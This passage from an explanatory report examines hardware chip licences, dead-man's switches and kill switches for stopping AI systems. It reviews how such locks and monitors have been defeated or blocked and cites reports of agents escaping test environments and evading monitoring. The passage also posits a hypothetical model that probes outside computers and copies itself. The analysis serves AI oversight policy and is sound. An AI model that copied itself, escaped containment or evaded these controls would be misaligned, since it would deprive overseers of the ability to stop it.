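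The product's apparent end suggests that customers dislike paying for hardware that someone else can keep switched off. It does not mean that the lock failed technically, and neither article reports that anyone broke it. Intel's lock was much less restrictive than a chip licence, since the processor still worked for customers who bought no extra features. An AI chip that did nothing without a regulator's permission would be harder to sell, unless the law required it or the lock let the manufacturer sell to countries that export controls would otherwise block.

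Nvidia's virtual-GPU software, which lets several users share one graphics chip, is a more durable precedent for distributing licences. Customers can get the licence it requires from Nvidia's cloud service or from a server in their own data centre, and a machine without a network connection can use a licence file installed on it. Regulators could distribute chip licences in the same three ways. But Nvidia's licence covers software, so it doesn't show whether a chip can prevent its owner from bypassing a licence check.

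### How soon could chips have such a lock?

Ansari rated the proposed mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as working systems or prototypes, and "near-term" ones need only engineering work. Mechanisms rated "requires R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are concepts with no clear way to build them.

| Part of the scheme | Ansari's rating, April 2026 |
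|---|---|
| Reporting large training runs to a regulator | Currently deployable |
| Licence checks using existing commercial security features | Near-term |
| Licence checks that resist a hostile state holding the chip | Requires R&D |
| A tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Security blocks that switch the chip off | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee processors | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically, speculative politically |
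| Joint signing of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

These ratings are Ansari's own reading of the published literature, with the more cautious view taken where sources disagreed. Chip companies may have made progress that they have not published. Still, it is plausible that the parts that work today depend on companies cooperating, and that anything able to stop an unwilling owner exists only as a proposal.

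CNAS estimates that developing tamper protection would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds four more years for the new chips to become widespread enough to matter. If chip firms had started in December 2026, the lock would have become widespread enough between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, people without licences could use older chips, although these would gradually fall short of what the newest models require.

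CNAS proposed working in stages to get some of the benefit sooner. Manufacturers would first put firmware licences on exported chips, then make chips tamper-evident, so that an attack leaves permanent marks for an inspector to find. Only later would they aim for chips that defeat the attack altogether. This order suits operator licensing within one country, because a regulator can send inspectors to a licensed data centre, and a company that depends on its operating permission has much to lose if they find such marks. Evidence of tampering is less useful when the chip is in a hidden building abroad.

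### From the operator's signature to the chip's licence

None of these designs includes a way to turn an operator's signature into a chip licence. The chip only checks for a valid signature from the licensing authority. Petrie's firmware paper says only that the chip manufacturer should probably not be the one to decide on licences, and the paper on security blocks treats that decision as outside its scope.

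*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) describes a way for a community to control an AI agent that affects it. Members spend a special voting currency for or against letting the agent run. The system adds up the square roots of the contributions on each side and squares the total, so that broad support counts for more than wealth. Five supporters who spend 4 units each score 100, while one opponent who spends 36 units scores 36. If support exceeds opposition by a set margin and the agent is within separate safety limits, the system issues a signed licence that names the model, the computing budget, the time window and the policy that applies. The chips halt when the budget or the time runs out.

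This replaces the regulator's private decision with a public vote, but it doesn't involve a licensed operator. Chandra and colleagues also describe the enforcement hardware as if prototypes existed, which is more optimistic than Ansari's findings. Their licence is useful because it specifies the model and the time window, both of which are missing from Petrie's.

An operator's signature could replace the vote. The design below is only an illustration, since nobody has published or built it. Suppose the engineer wants to run a model on 64 chips for 24 hours, starting at 8 a.m. on Tuesday.

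1. The rack sends her signing device a nonce and the device numbers of the 64 chips.
2. Her device checks her face and displays the request, and she signs the authorisation.
3. A server run for the regulator, the licence issuer, receives the authorisation. It checks that her operator licence is valid and covers this class of model, that the chips are registered to her employer, and that it has not seen the nonce before.
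4. The issuer signs 64 chip licences. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, each chip needs about 1.56 × 10<sup>14</sup> cycles for 24 hours, roughly a sixth of the allowance in Petrie's sample. Each licence also contains the model's fingerprint, the end time and a hash of the engineer's authorisation.
5. Every chip makes Petrie's four checks, compares the fingerprint with the model's files and starts work.
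6. At 8 a.m. on Wednesday the chips halt. Each signs a report of what it ran and for how long, and the issuer files the reports with the authorisation.

The extra information in step 4 is essential. Petrie's licence has no date, so without an end time the employer could keep the 64 licences and use them next month, after the engineer had left. The licence also doesn't name a model, so the chips would run anything for 24 hours.

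Both additions need more from the hardware. To enforce an end time, a chip needs a clock that its owner cannot set back, and O'Gara and colleagues list real-time clocks among the components for such mechanisms. To enforce the fingerprint, the chip must control everything it runs. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting the most valuable models, would have AI chips check a signature on all code before running it, down to the small routines that perform individual calculations. It warns that an attacker could still combine approved routines to extract data secretly. A matching fingerprint therefore shows that the right model is present, but not that everything done with it is permitted.

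A smaller difficulty with counting cycles is that chips change speed as they heat up and cool down. A chip that averaged 2.0 billion cycles a second would use up its allowance after 21.6 hours, and if the job needed all 64 chips, the other 63 would have to wait. The issuer could allow enough cycles for the fastest chip and rely on the end time to stop the rest. Without an end time, that larger allowance would let a chip averaging 1.7 billion run for more than 28 hours.

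Hourly licences would let the regulator stop the run sooner, but the issuer would have to sign 1,536 of them. A computer could do that easily, but a chip with 100 of Petrie's fuses to spare would use them up in just over four days. With 10,000 security blocks per chip, the same run would need more than 15 million signatures. A million such chips on hourly licences would need almost three million signatures a second, so the most tamper-resistant design is also the hardest to combine with quick cancellation.

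Everyone involved would have to rely on people and machines they could not fully check:

| Party | What it must trust |
|---|---|
| The engineer | Her device displays the request she is really signing, and the issuer does not attach her name to other runs |
| Her employer | The issuer answers valid requests promptly and keeps them confidential, and the chip manufacturer has added no hidden way to read data |
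| The licence issuer | The register of operators is correct, the signing device really checked her face, and the manufacturer's list of chips is accurate |
| The regulator | The issuer signs only when a licensed operator has asked, and the manufacturer protects the key that signs firmware |

The regulator's trust in the issuer is the weakest point. Chandra and colleagues observe that whoever holds the key that the chips accept is the real authority. In this illustration the chips check the issuer's signature but not the engineer's, so a corrupt employee at the issuer, or a thief with its key, could create valid chip licences for a run that no operator had requested. The hash of the authorisation would expose the fraud only if someone later looked for the matching document.

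The chips could check both the engineer's signature and the issuer's. The issuer would pass on the engineer's authorisation with her certificate from the licensing body, and a chip would start only if the whole chain was valid. A thief would then need a licensed operator's key as well as the issuer's. This would be practical for a guarantee processor and perhaps for firmware, but hard to fit into blocks of 40,000 transistors. The chips would also have to find out when an operator had lost her licence. The licensing body could issue certificates that last only a day, but then no one could start a run if its server was down for more than a day.

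## Can an AI system be shut down from a distance?

Without intervention, the engineer's chips would halt at 8 a.m. on Monday, when her authorisation expires. But suppose the model starts probing outside computers at 9 a.m. on Sunday, and the regulator wants to stop it from an office in another city. The regulator could send a stop signal or, if the chips had a dead-man's switch, refuse to renew their permission to run.

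A stop signal can work in a fraction of a second if nobody blocks it. A dead-man's switch is usually slower, since the chips keep working until their current permission runs out.

### When the owner resists

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* favours an expiring licence over a stop signal because the chip's owner can block a signal, for example by filtering network traffic or unplugging a cable. The owner has a reason to let a licence renewal through, because the chip stops without it.

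Petrie reaches the same conclusion by considering a stolen or smuggled chip. It may be in an unknown place, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, with no internet connection. A regulator could not send it a stop signal, but the chip would still stop when its permission expired, unless the owner could break the lock or forge a renewal.

A rule about where chips may operate could also unintentionally create a dead-man's switch. In one version, a chip would run only if it could exchange timed messages with a trusted computer nearby, since a fast reply shows that the two are close together. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* points out that whoever controlled that computer could shut down a particular chip by ignoring its messages. Anonymous messages would make it harder to single out one chip, unless the trusted computer answered only chips that identified themselves.

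### When the owner cooperates

Petrie's reasons for ruling out a stop signal do not apply to a registered data centre, which has a known address, a working network and staff who answer the telephone. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (2026), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, says a local cut-off is probably "technically trivial", since someone can unplug a cable. For a company that wants to stop its own model, a stop signal is better than a dead-man's switch because it acts sooner and lets lawful work continue if the regulator's computers fail.

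However, the owner's cooperation does not guarantee that the signal will get through. The AI model may have broad access to the owner's computers, and Ma and Forzani assume that a model or a hostile person might try to intercept or block a signal from outside. A data centre could reduce this risk by sending stop signals over a separate network that the model cannot reach. Each chip could also return a signed receipt when it halted. If a receipt did not arrive within a minute, staff would cut the power to that chip's server.

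The owner may also become less cooperative when a shutdown would be expensive. Vermeer argues that companies have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where building one is easy, because stopping a system disrupts their operations and puts them at a competitive disadvantage. A data centre could therefore have both a stop signal, which would normally halt the chips within seconds, and a dead-man's switch, which would halt them later if somebody had blocked the signal.

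### How long would the chips keep running?

With a dead-man's switch, the longest time that a dangerous run could continue is:

**longest run-on = time to notice and decide + time left on the current licence + time on stockpiled licences**

The worst case occurs when a chip renews its licence just before the regulator decides to stop it. Suppose it takes three hours to notice the problem and decide what to do. The table compares chips that hold only their current licence with chips that also keep one spare, which they replace as soon as they start using it.

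| Licence length | Longest run-on with no spare | Longest run-on with one spare | Licensing outage that every chip survives with one spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 4 hours | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| One day | 27 hours | 51 hours | 1 day |
| One week | 7 days 3 hours | 14 days 3 hours | 1 week |

The last column is shorter than a chip's full allowance because the outage might begin just as the chip is about to fetch a new spare. Without spares, any outage could stop some chips, since some licences will always be about to expire. A one-hour outage would then stop about 4% of chips if they had daily licences that expired at evenly spread times, and all of them if they had hourly licences.

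Daily licences might be useless for stopping the engineer's weekend run. Suppose her chips renew their licences at 6 p.m. each day and the regulator decides at noon on Sunday to stop them. With no spare licence, the chips run until 6 p.m. on Sunday, nine hours after the probing began. With one spare, they can run until 6 p.m. on Monday, so the run finishes on Monday morning as planned. Hourly licences with one spare would stop it by 2 p.m. on Sunday.

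Hourly licences would need a very dependable service. A service that worked 99.9% of the time would still be down for almost nine hours a year. If those hours came in a single outage, chips with one spare licence would stand idle for about seven or eight of them if licences were hourly, but would keep running if licences were daily. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to allow time to restore communication. He also suggests sending licences by satellite or carrying them to the data centre on storage devices.

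Every extra hour of protection against an outage can also let a dangerous run continue for an extra hour. Issuing several short licences instead of one long one improves this trade-off. A chip with a single 24-hour licence might lose its permission moments after the licensing service failed, while a chip that always kept 23 spare one-hour licences would last at least 23 hours. Both could run for up to 24 hours after the regulator stopped issuing licences, so the short licences protect much better against outages without increasing the maximum time a dangerous run could continue. However, they require signing and checking 24 times as many licences.

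These figures assume that the chips run continuously. If each licence allowed a set amount of work, as O'Gara and colleagues describe, a chip that ran for half of each day would take two days to use up a one-day allowance, unless the licence also had an end time.

Power cuts would also be a problem. Petrie's security blocks have no allowance each time they are switched on, so a data centre could not resume work until it had new licences. Restarting 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would take a billion signatures. A licensing service that could sign 230,000 a second, enough to renew the licences of a million such chips twice a day, would need more than an hour to produce them, even if it served no one else. The service would therefore need spare capacity, and a hospital or power company that relied on such chips would need another way to work while it waited.

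### Reducing the time to decide

With hourly licences, most of the delay is the three hours spent noticing and deciding. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities every minute. That would cut the longest delay from four hours to three hours and one minute, but every chip would stop if the licensing service took more than a minute to restart. The regulator might gain more by deciding faster.

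Noticing misbehaviour may be harder than deciding how to respond to it. Anthropic tested its monitoring of Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, according to Axios. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. Anthropic designed the attacks for the test, so the results do not show how often ordinary misbehaviour goes unnoticed. But they do show a weakness of automatic renewal. If nobody notices an attack, the licensing service will keep renewing the AI system's licence, however short each licence is.

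One remedy is to stop certain runs automatically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to prevent very large training runs. Among other measures, hardware could shut down a cluster of chips automatically if it exceeded a set limit. The paper cites proposed limits of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second for a cluster and 10<sup>25</sup> operations in total for a training run. An automatic shutdown avoids the delay of a human decision, but it detects only size. The engineer's 64 chips would stay far below both limits, however dangerous her model became. The paper also notes that better training methods would make any fixed limit out of date, so experts would have to revise it regularly.

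For smaller runs, companies can make much of the decision in advance. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill-switch system has "no prayer" without the right policies. For the weekend run, the policy might be to stop the job at once if it tries to reach an outside computer, and to review the stop afterwards. An occasional false alarm would usually do less harm than a three-hour delay during a real attack.

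### A kill switch tested in circuit designs

In April 2026 a Princeton undergraduate thesis described a working design for a stop signal inside a chip. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, added a small circuit to a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most large AI models. The process has four steps:

1. A trusted monitor outside the chip decides that the model must stop and sends a 64-byte message.
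2. The added circuit watches the data that the GPU writes to its memory and picks out the message. Neither the operating system nor the AI model can see the circuit doing this.
3. The circuit checks the message with a secret key stored on the chip. It also checks a counter, so that nobody can reuse an old message.
4. If both checks succeed, the circuit disables the GPU's computing or slows it down.

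Checking the shutdown message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second at 1.8 billion cycles a second. Almost all the delay in a real shutdown would therefore come from detecting the problem and delivering the message. The circuit would occupy less than one millionth of the chip's area.

Forzani wrote the circuit in a hardware design language and verified it in two small open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The circuit accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones and switched as intended. These results are good evidence that the logic works and would cost little, but nobody has built the circuit into a commercial AI chip. A thief who extracted the stored key might be able to forge a command. Petrie's main design avoids this risk by keeping no secrets on the chip.

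Forzani also tried to get around message blocking by hiding the stop signal in ordinary English sentences. The signal is encoded in a language model's numerical representation of the sentences' meaning, so a simple filter looking for 64 unusual bytes would not find it. The GPU has to run a language model to recover the signal.

The disguise was imperfect. A statistical test of how natural the wording is could pick out the disguised sentences, and the program that decoded them used the GPU in a recognisably different way from normal AI work. An owner who noticed either sign could block the signal. Even a perfectly disguised signal could not reach a disconnected chip if the owner let in no outside text. Forzani's switch therefore suits an owner who wants protection from a misbehaving model, but the argument for using a dead-man's switch against a hostile owner still holds.

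### What Nvidia's Sentry stops

Nvidia's Sentry is software for stopping AI agents that runs on the BlueField-4, a separate processor that handles a server's network traffic. NVIDIA (2026) announced it on 28 September in *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform*, after several AI companies reported that agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems that should have been off limits.

Sentry relies on the agent and the model being separate. The model runs on GPUs and produces text. The agent is a program that sends requests to the model and acts on the answers, for example by opening files or contacting websites. In Nvidia's design, the agent runs on an ordinary processor called Vera, and everything it sends to the model must pass through the BlueField-4.

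*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) explains that the system decrypts this traffic and compares each request with the company's rules. It also inspects the memory in which the agent is running to check that nobody has altered the program, and uses other AI models to look for unusual behaviour. If the agent breaks a rule, Sentry can contain it within milliseconds. The agent cannot turn Sentry off because Sentry runs on a different processor and does not depend on the agent's computer being trustworthy.

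Sentry therefore isolates an agent. Nvidia does not describe it as switching off a GPU, and the model can keep answering other agents. *How NVIDIA OpenShell Reference Architecture Secures and Governs AI Agent Workloads at Scale* (NVIDIA, 2026) includes models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among those an agent might use. These may run in another company's data centre, where Sentry's owner does not control the chips.

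This narrow reach has advantages. One rack of Vera processors can support more than 11,000 agents at once, and quarantining one need not disturb the others. In the weekend run, Sentry could block the model's first attempt to contact an outside computer without the regulator's involvement, provided the engineer's company had written a rule against such contact.

But Sentry would not enforce an operator licence. The company that owns the servers sets the rules, so Sentry protects that company from its own agents but does not protect the public from the company. It would also do little to stop a dangerous training run, which need not involve an agent. WWT, a technology integrator, describes the BlueField-4 as the main point of control for traffic between racks, but GPUs within one rack exchange data without going through it. Lacsina reasonably calls the system a safety net, not a universal off-switch,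 in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue* (2026).

### From one chip to a data centre

A shutdown can affect anything from a single user to a whole building. *AI Kill Switches* (2026), by Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and colleagues at Georgetown University's CSET research centre, divides the possible interventions into levels, from the physical hardware up to the software and networks through which an AI system acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", who has technical control of the switch and may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The action at each level can be narrow or broad. For example, a network company might block one internet address or disconnect many.

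The table applies this approach to the switches that could matter for an operator licensing scheme:

| Action | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Block a user's account | That user's access to the model | The same user with another account or provider |
| Block an internet address | Traffic to or from that address | The same attack from a different address |
| Quarantine an agent | One agent's access to the model and its tools | Other agents, and the model itself |
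| Disconnect one chip | The work on that chip | The same job restarted on other chips |
| Disconnect a data centre | Everything running there | A copy of the model in another data centre |
| Stop renewing chip licences | Locked chips, once their allowance runs out | Chips without a lock |

The right response depends on the incident. Feldgoise and colleagues suggest that blocking an address, an account or a chip could stop a criminal misusing a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its developer's knowledge may require several broader actions by different organisations.

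An escaped copy is the hardest case because a model is a set of files. If the engineer's model had copied itself to rented computers in another country on Sunday morning, halting her 64 chips at noon would have left the copy running. The regulator would have had to find it, identify the company that owned the computers and persuade that company to act. Vermeer told Hall that shutting AI systems down worldwide would be "almost impossible", although he thinks local action could have been enough for the incidents reported so far.

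According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials would need to know several things before ordering a shutdown, including where the incident is coming from, which is the least disruptive action that would halt it, who controls the necessary switch and how to contact them. The AI system would keep running while officials found the answers. A register of data centres with 24-hour contact details could save hours and would be much cheaper than a new chip.

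Officials would also need to check that the system had stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests measuring a data centre's power use and perhaps its heat, while allowing for any backup generators. If only some servers had to stop, inspectors or cameras could confirm that staff had unplugged them. For chips that nobody can visit, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a licensing authority could prove it had issued no licence for a chip, which would show anyone who trusted the lock that the chip was not working. This is harder than proving that a licence exists, because the authority cannot simply produce a document.

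### Stopping a system that others depend on

A broad shutdown is easier to carry out than a precise one, but it harms more people. If the engineer's 64 chips were among 100,000 in a data centre, cutting the power to the building would also stop the other 99,936, some of which might be handling hospital records or bank payments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* therefore recommends keeping important non-AI computing out of AI data centres, so that officials can shut down an AI data centre without interrupting those services.

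Ma and Forzani object that fully shutting down even a single chip also stops harmless programs running on it. They add that the switch becomes a single point of failure, because one fault or false command disables everything on the chip. Partly for this reason, they prefer to slow the chip instead. A complete stop makes sense when the danger is certain and severe, but a regulator will rarely be certain in the first few minutes.

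Sudden stops can also leave work half finished. If an agent halts after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the money is missing until somebody corrects the records, unless the bank's software can complete or reverse the transfer. Giving the agent a minute to finish would avoid this, but a malicious agent could use the minute to do more damage. It would be safer for the bank's software to reverse incomplete transfers, since the agent could then lose its access immediately.

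Shutting down a large training run mainly wastes computing time. Developers save copies of a model during training so that they can resume after a fault. If a run on 50,000 chips saved a copy every half hour, an abrupt halt would waste up to 25,000 chip-hours. This loss is significant but predictable, and the developer could reduce it by saving more often. Saved copies would not recover the time a hospital loses when a diagnostic system shuts down in the middle of a shift.

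Refineries and chemical plants offer a useful precedent because, as Feldgoise and colleagues note, they have safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. But the engineers who design these systems know which valves should close and what state the plant should end up in. An AI model may support thousands of businesses that its developer knows little about, and losing the model could be dangerous for some of them. Organisations that provide essential services would need a tested way to work without it, such as a second supplier, simpler software or staff who could do the job by hand.

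*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes a permanent allowance for safe jobs, which would also limit the harm if the licensing service failed. If authorities used the allowance to approve the most popular models, most chips that only ran finished models might never need a licence, and a failure would mainly affect developers.

If a hospital's approved model later turned out to help criminals find security flaws, the authority could not reliably withdraw its approval. A safer rule would let approved models run for a fixed period after a licence expired, perhaps a month. This would give the hospital time to find a replacement, but the authority would have to accept that the model could run for that month even if it was the source of the danger.

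## How well have hardware locks held, and what do they leave uncovered?

A dead-man's switch can stop the engineer's chips only if the lock behind it works. Nobody sells an AI chip that checks operating licences, so there is no record of attacks on one. The nearest evidence comes from other kinds of lock, used on graphics cards, games consoles and data-centre processors. Attackers have defeated locks on all three, using methods that range from a free download to opening the machine.

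### A speed limit that its maker switched off

In February 2021 Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for video games, with a lock that cut its mining speed by about half when it detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners were buying so many graphics cards that players struggled to find any. Nvidia said nobody could remove the limit because the chip, its firmware and its driver (the software through which a computer controls the card) checked one another.

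A month later Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally included internal code to switch the limit off in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but miners already had copies. In May 2021 the company released cards with a revised limiter. By August a mining program could recover about 70% of the full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced software that restored all of it on most of the restricted cards. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer served a purpose.

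A licence check is simpler than the limiter, which had to detect one kind of computation while miners kept disguising it. But an accident like the one with the driver could also defeat a firmware licence. Manufacturers make test versions of their firmware with some checks turned off, and secure boot accepts any version that carries a valid signature. If a signed test version leaked, it could unlock every chip that accepted it. The manufacturer could block it with an update, but a hostile owner would not install the update.

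### Stolen certificates and permanent flaws

In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia and took what it said was about a terabyte of data. One of its demands was that Nvidia remove the mining limit. The group then published some of the data, including two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. Criminals soon used them to sign malware so that it appeared to come from Nvidia.

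Both certificates had expired, one in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them so that old equipment would keep working. An expiry date gives no protection in cases that the checking software exempts. Microsoft could limit the damage by distributing a blocklist of drivers, and most Windows users had good reason to want it.

The stolen certificates were for Windows software, so the thieves could not use them to replace the firmware on Nvidia's chips. The theft of a firmware key would be far more serious for a licensing scheme, because the thief could sign firmware that lacked the licence check, and every chip that trusted the key would run it. Owners who wanted to escape the licence would install this firmware and refuse any update that cancelled the key.

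Some hardware faults cannot be fixed by an update. In April 2018 researchers published a flaw in the start-up code of the Nvidia Tegra X1, the main chip in the Nintendo Switch games console. The flaw let owners run any software they liked. Because the code was a permanent part of the chip, Nintendo could not repair the nearly 15 million consoles it had sold, and could only put corrected chips in new ones. Building a licence check into permanent circuitry likewise prevents the designer from correcting it, as well as preventing owners from changing it.

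### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Attestation and many other protections depend on trusted execution environments. Ansari calls the history of Intel's SGX, one of the best-known versions, cautionary, and lists earlier attacks on it called Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe. In autumn 2025 university researchers published three more attacks on such environments:

| Attack | Cost of equipment | Products affected | Result |
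|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | About $50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Access to protected data, and false attestation |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Theft of the key that signs attestation reports |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with newer DDR5 memory | Theft of attestation keys, including on fully updated machines |

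All three attacks require physical access to the connection between a processor and its memory. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks. That is a reasonable answer to a cloud customer, but not to a regulator who suspects the data centre's owner. The weakness is in how the processors encrypt their memory, so a complete fix would probably need new hardware.

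TEE.fail also undermined the protection on Nvidia's AI chips, and did not require opening one. According to Ansari, the H100 produces an attestation report, which a trusted execution environment on the server's main processor verifies. With keys stolen from the main processor, an attacker could convince a remote customer that a model was running in protected mode when it was not. In a licensing scheme, the same attack could mislead a regulator about what a chip had run. The attack would not make a locked chip work without a licence, because the lock is on the AI chip itself.

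An attestation key can be copied, so a thief who extracts one from a single server can use it in many places. A service that checks only that a report comes from a genuine Intel processor would accept reports signed with any of the copies. A chip licensing scheme could detect the copying because its licences name individual chips. If one chip appeared to be working in two cities, the issuer could notice and cancel its key.

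### One chip at a time, or all at once

The miners needed only to download a program, whereas someone using Battering RAM has to attach a device to each server. This difference matters more to a regulator than whether a lock is breakable at all. Suppose that one group of attackers finds a way to unlock chips in a laboratory, one by one, and another group finds a flaw that all the chips share. With invented but plausible costs, the two compare as follows:

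| | Laboratory work on each chip | Flaw shared by all chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of developing the attack | $1 million | $10 million |
| Further cost per chip | $20,000 | $10 |
| Total for 100 chips | $3 million | $10 million |
| Total for 10,000 chips | $201 million | $10.1 million |

The laboratory method is cheaper than the alternative for a hundred chips, but costs about 20 times as much for ten thousand. A lock that attackers can open only in a laboratory might therefore still prevent most large training runs, which need thousands of chips. It would be much less effective against someone who needed 64 chips for a weekend.

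Petrie designed the security blocks to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, mainly by a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend. Such a project could afford laboratory work at $20,000 a chip, so the design has to make each chip much harder to unlock. Petrie relies on redundancy, so that an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks on each chip.

A simple calculation supports this for physical attacks. If an attacker had to alter 5,000 of a chip's 10,000 blocks, and each alteration had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining the circuits next to it, only about one chip in 150 would survive. At $30,000 a chip, the attacker would destroy nearly $4.5 million worth of hardware for each chip that worked. Petrie adds that the circuits on the most advanced chips are too fine for the most common editing tools to resolve.

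Redundancy is much weaker against a mistake that all the blocks share. If the circuit that checks signatures has a fault, 10,000 copies of it have the same fault. A thief with the authority's private key could sign valid authorisations without tampering with any blocks. An attacker might also find a way to run a model using only parts of the chip that no block controls, and Petrie recommends auditing the layout to rule this out. Petrie's suggested mix of block designs would help against shared mistakes, but separate teams would need to create the designs, since one team may make the same error twice.

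### Who is attacking the lock?

Ansari argues that "tamper-proof" is a misleading standard, because a lock that defeats one kind of attacker may not delay another. The survey divides attackers into three classes:

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | What the lock should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Companies avoiding licence costs or reporting rules | Altered firmware, disguised workloads, flaws in the licence check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
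| Well-funded groups that are not part of a state | Reading secrets from a chip's power use, disturbing its voltage during a check | Make cheating cost more than complying |
| States with specialist laboratories | Editing circuits, reverse engineering, a hidden weakness added during manufacture | Leave evidence that inspectors can find |

According to Ansari, existing techniques such as signed firmware can in principle deal with the first class of attacker. But the RAND researchers who proposed offline licensing warned that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Chip makers designed those features to keep cloud customers separate from one another, so the second class of attacker already has an opening.

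Ansari thinks even a state would struggle to edit thousands of chips individually. The greater danger is that it could add a weakness during design or in the factory, where a single change reaches every chip. Petrie suggests taking apart a sample of finished chips and comparing them with the design. This could work well against a change made to the whole production run, but less well if the weakness were already in the design the inspectors used.

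For states, Ansari proposes the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check whether countries have diverted nuclear material. A country may be able to break the seal on its own equipment, but it cannot hide that it has done so. Tamper-evident chips would apply the same principle, and they are a more realistic goal than unbreakable locks. Inspectors would need to examine only a small share of the chips. If an owner has altered 5% of the 50,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who examine 60 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

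But if the owner has altered only 64 of the 50,000, the same inspection has about a 7% chance of finding one. Inspectors would also arrive long after a dangerous weekend run had ended. Evidence of tampering can therefore expose large-scale cheating, but it is poor protection against one small run that does its damage in a few hours.

### The signing service as a target

An attacker who controls the service that issues chip licences does not need to open any chips. The service answers requests all day, so its computers must accept messages from outside. It can keep its private key in a hardware security module, a hardened device that signs documents but does not release the key. An intruder could still send false requests to the device for as long as the break-in lasted. The firmware licences in Petrie's earlier design carry no date, so an intruder could use one night's access to stockpile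 licences for later.

AI has made such break-ins cheaper. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on two OpenAI models in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over the cyber range, a simulated network for testing attacks, without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had hardened the network and had not deliberately left a way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

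The conditions favoured the models. The testers had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models extra access at the start. The result does not show that a model could take over a licensing service, which would have staff watching for intruders, but it suggests that the service should expect frequent and skilful attempts, since $10,000 would pay for about 60.

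Quorum signing would force an intruder to break into several organisations, provided they did not all use the same software. The service could also place a simple, separate machine in front of the signing device to block requests for unregistered chips or for more than a day's allowance per chip. An intruder in the main system could then do only limited damage before somebody noticed.

### Why a key fixed in silicon ages badly

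A chip designed in 2027 might go on sale in 2029 and still be working in 2035. Signatures checked against a public key wired into it have to resist forgery for all that time. Recent progress in attacking RSA, an older, widely used signature method, shows how hard it is to predict whether a key will last. Anyone who can factor the very large number in an RSA public key (find the two primes that multiply to give it) can forge signatures.

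The largest RSA challenge number publicly factored stayed at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026. The record then rose twice in 16 days, first to 862 bits and then to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). AI coding agents had adapted existing software to run on GPUs. Stephen Weis of Anthropic, who set the second record, said that organisations with many data-centre GPUs could now break 1,024-bit keys.

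The RSA records do not break Petrie's design, because it uses elliptic-curve signatures, which rest on a different mathematical problem. The best known attack by ordinary computers on a typical 256-bit curve needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, so many that a faster program would make almost no difference. The RSA records came from better use of known methods on available machines, not from a new mathematical idea. That was enough to produce new records in less than a month, after six years without one.

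A large quantum computer could break both kinds of signature. Under a draft timetable NIST published in 2024, US government systems would stop using elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. If locked AI chips became widespread between 2032 and 2034, as the estimates from CNAS and Ansari imply, their signatures would be outdated within a few years. Ansari notes that a method built into the circuits can be changed only by replacing the hardware. Petrie therefore wants some of the blocks to use quantum-resistant methods from the start.

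A sound signature method can also fail because somebody uses it badly. In 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that Sony had made the elementary mistake of reusing a random number when signing PlayStation 3 software. Elliptic-curve signatures need a new random number each time, and the reuse allowed outsiders to calculate Sony's private key. They could then sign their own software, and consoles that checked signatures correctly would accept it.

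### Computing power without a lock

Even a perfect lock would cover only the chips that have one, and existing AI chips have none. Some of these chips are already where US regulators cannot inspect them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is roughly a million chips.

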